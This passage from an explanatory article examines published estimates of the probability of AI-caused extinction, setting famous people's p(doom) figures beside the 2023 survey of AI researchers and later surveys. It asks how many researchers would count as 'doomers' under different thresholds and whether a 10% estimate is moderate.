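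| Person | Estimate | Date | Time span | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 90% or more | On a blogger's list, March 2023 | Not stated | Catastrophe |
| Liron Shapira | About 50% | February 2026 | A couple of decades | A future with less value ahead of it than behind it |
| Katja Grace | 10% to 90% | 2024 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | Reported February 2024 | Not stated | Reports differ |
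| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | August 2026 | Not stated | "Doom", not defined further |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | September 2026 | Ten years | Extinction |
| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Reported September 2026 | Not stated | "Doom", not defined further |
| 88 superforecasters | 0.38% (median) | 2022 | By 2100 | Extinction |

If "doomer" means someone who expects the worst, the complaint is fair for Hinton and Amodei, who both think catastrophe is much less likely than not, but not for Yudkowsky. His figure is old and second-hand, but it is consistent with his statement in *TIME* the same month that the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that everyone dies.

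Hubinger's estimate is harder to classify because "more than 10%" has no upper limit. According to Common Dreams, he also said that "the risk from present models is low", so his estimate concerns systems that companies haven't built yet.

### Why the numbers compare poorly

Hubinger's figure is lower than Amodei's, but it may describe a greater danger because it covers only ten years. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction would be about 41% within 50 years (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) and about 65% within a century (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Hubinger hasn't said that the risk would stay constant, though. If nearly all of it falls in the next few years, his estimate for the century might be only slightly higher than for the decade. Nobody can rank his estimate against Hinton's, which has no deadline, without knowing how Hubinger expects the risk to change over time.

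The outcome that a risk estimate refers to can change as journalists repeat the number. In February 2024, Axios reported that Amodei saw a 10% to 25% chance of AI destroying humanity. In September 2026, Axios gave the same range as his estimate of "a catastrophic outcome", which could include disasters that humanity recovers from.

The estimates themselves sometimes change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Wikipedia's list of estimates and puts Hinton at 50%, which would make him a borderline doomer by the stricter definitions. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

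When risk estimates are close to 100%, a small difference between them means a large difference in the chance of survival. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99%, while Axios reports his estimate as 99.99%. Humanity's chance of survival is 1% by the first figure and 0.01% by the second, a hundredfold difference.

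Estimates also depend on what people do about the risk. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, estimated a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He added, "It depends on what we do next," and urged companies to slow their largest training runs.

### What researchers said in 2023

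Famous people's estimates are a poor guide to what the field thinks. The largest source of estimates from ordinary researchers is the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey went out in autumn 2023 to people who had published in the past year at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part.

Each participant received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues adds the exact shares shown in the last column.

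| What would cause it | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first. It should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways that AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, but the medians exaggerate the effect. Many people answer in round numbers, so when the share who say 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. Some of that four-point difference may also be due to chance.

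Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think researchers' training might protect them from an effect that large, but don't know whether it does.

Critics also questioned who had answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said the survey may have attracted junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard". Junior people probably didn't affect the results much, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely participants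 thought extremely bad outcomes were. People keen to be heard might have, because participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates and may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

The survey's organizers are part of the dispute too. Grace, who led it, is the central figure of *The New Yorker*'s "O.K., Doomer", and Harlan Stewart, now at MIRI, was one of her co-authors. Their involvement is a reason to check the method, but it doesn't change what the participants wrote. Grace's organization, AI Impacts, points out in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey answered two differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the answers were similar.

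### What later surveys add

The 2023 answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Several groups have asked about the risk more recently, but most asked a different question.

Field emailed 1,090 AI experts and received 111 replies. He asked them to agree or disagree with statements, so his results don't give a distribution of p(doom). Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. Neither "doomer" nor its opposites can describe that combination of views.

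The sample also included a few safety researchers, most from a fellowship program that Field belonged to. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The safety researchers knew more about the arguments for the risk. That knowledge may have made them more worried, or people who were already worried may have gone into safety research and learned the arguments there.

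A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK reported the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". An open question shows what comes to mind first. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about something already happening, so the result is compatible with the 2023 figures.

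People who choose to attend an event about AI risk give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the 2023 question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The attendees were probably more worried than most people, and the adapted question was about AI development that went "unimpeded", so this isn't evidence that researchers' estimates have risen tenfold.

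The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Their forecasts implied that the risk would be about five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. A single p(doom) doesn't show this difference, because it averages over the speeds a person considers possible. Two people who agree on how dangerous each speed would be could still give very different totals if they disagree on how likely each speed is.

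In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, about 35% of participants said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much to measure a trend. If a doomer is anyone who wants AI slowed, most of the researchers in the newer survey are doomers, including any who think extinction is very unlikely.

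Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the results of expert polls. A person who asks a chatbot for the odds may therefore believe that experts agree on about 10%, even though they disagree.

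### How many researchers would be doomers?

None of these later surveys repeats the 2023 question with a comparable sample of researchers, so the 2023 answers remain the best basis for estimating how many researchers would count as doomers. The number depends on the threshold, and people have used at least three. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* called a group of forecasters "doom-y" because three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The blogger who listed famous people's estimates in March 2023 required more than 50%. The LessWrong member who wrote the long essay against the word had taken "doomer" to mean about 80%.

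With a threshold of 10%, about 620 of the 1,321 participants who answered the survey's first question, or 47%, would be doomers.

The published summaries give only limits on the share of participants above the higher lines. The middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points and the median was 5%, so that range started no higher than 5% and ended no higher than 24%. At most a quarter of participants, then, could have said 50% or more. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about 5% of participants said 70% or more, which puts at least that many above a 50% line. No more than about 5% could have said 80% or more.

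| Lowest estimate that makes someone a doomer | Share of researchers | Number out of 1,321 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | About 620 |
| 50% | Between about 5% and 25% | About 66 to 330 |
| 80% | At most about 5% | At most about 66 |

The true share at 50% may well be near the bottom of its range. In a separate question, participants assumed that machines would one day do every task better than people and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Only one in ten gave the worst outcome 25% or more.

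The answers of the 85% of contacted researchers who didn't respond could have changed these shares considerably. If all of them would have answered below 10%, which is very unlikely, the share above that line would fall from 47% of respondents to about 7% of everyone contacted.

Ruth, the researcher who puts the chance of extinction this century at 10%, would be a doomer by the lowest of the three lines. So would 41% of the people who answered the question about the next 100 years, although that question also counted permanent disempowerment. That is too large a share of the profession to fit TechTarget's definition of doomerism as a fringe view. A line at 80% would limit the word to a fringe, but it would exclude nearly everyone in the table of famous estimates.

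### Is 10% a moderate estimate?

One reading is that Ruth's 10% is moderate and "doomer" misdescribes her. She thinks humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction this century, and a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain isn't predicting rain. Many researchers share this mix of hope and worry. In the 2023 survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them, about a third of all participants, still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Ruth is somewhat more worried than the average researcher in her field, but not unusual.

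The other reading is that a 10% chance of extinction is extreme by ordinary standards, so calling it moderate is also misleading. In Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance of dying is about 17%, which is within both Hinton's range and Amodei's. The player will probably survive, but few people would call the game moderately risky. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance that everyone dies means 800 million expected deaths, about 13 times the number of people who die in a year.

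Some people who assess risk professionally seem to agree that the danger is hard to accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause. A sceptic could still call 10% an extreme forecast, since it is about 26 times the superforecasters' median.

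Both readings can be right, because one is about Ruth and the other is about the danger. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 10% death rate is describing a very dangerous operation, but nobody would call her a pessimist if the evidence supports that figure. A reporter who doesn't want to make the person sound extreme with "doomer", or the risk sound small with "moderate", can print the number, which fits in most headlines, and give the outcome and deadline it refers to in the first paragraph.
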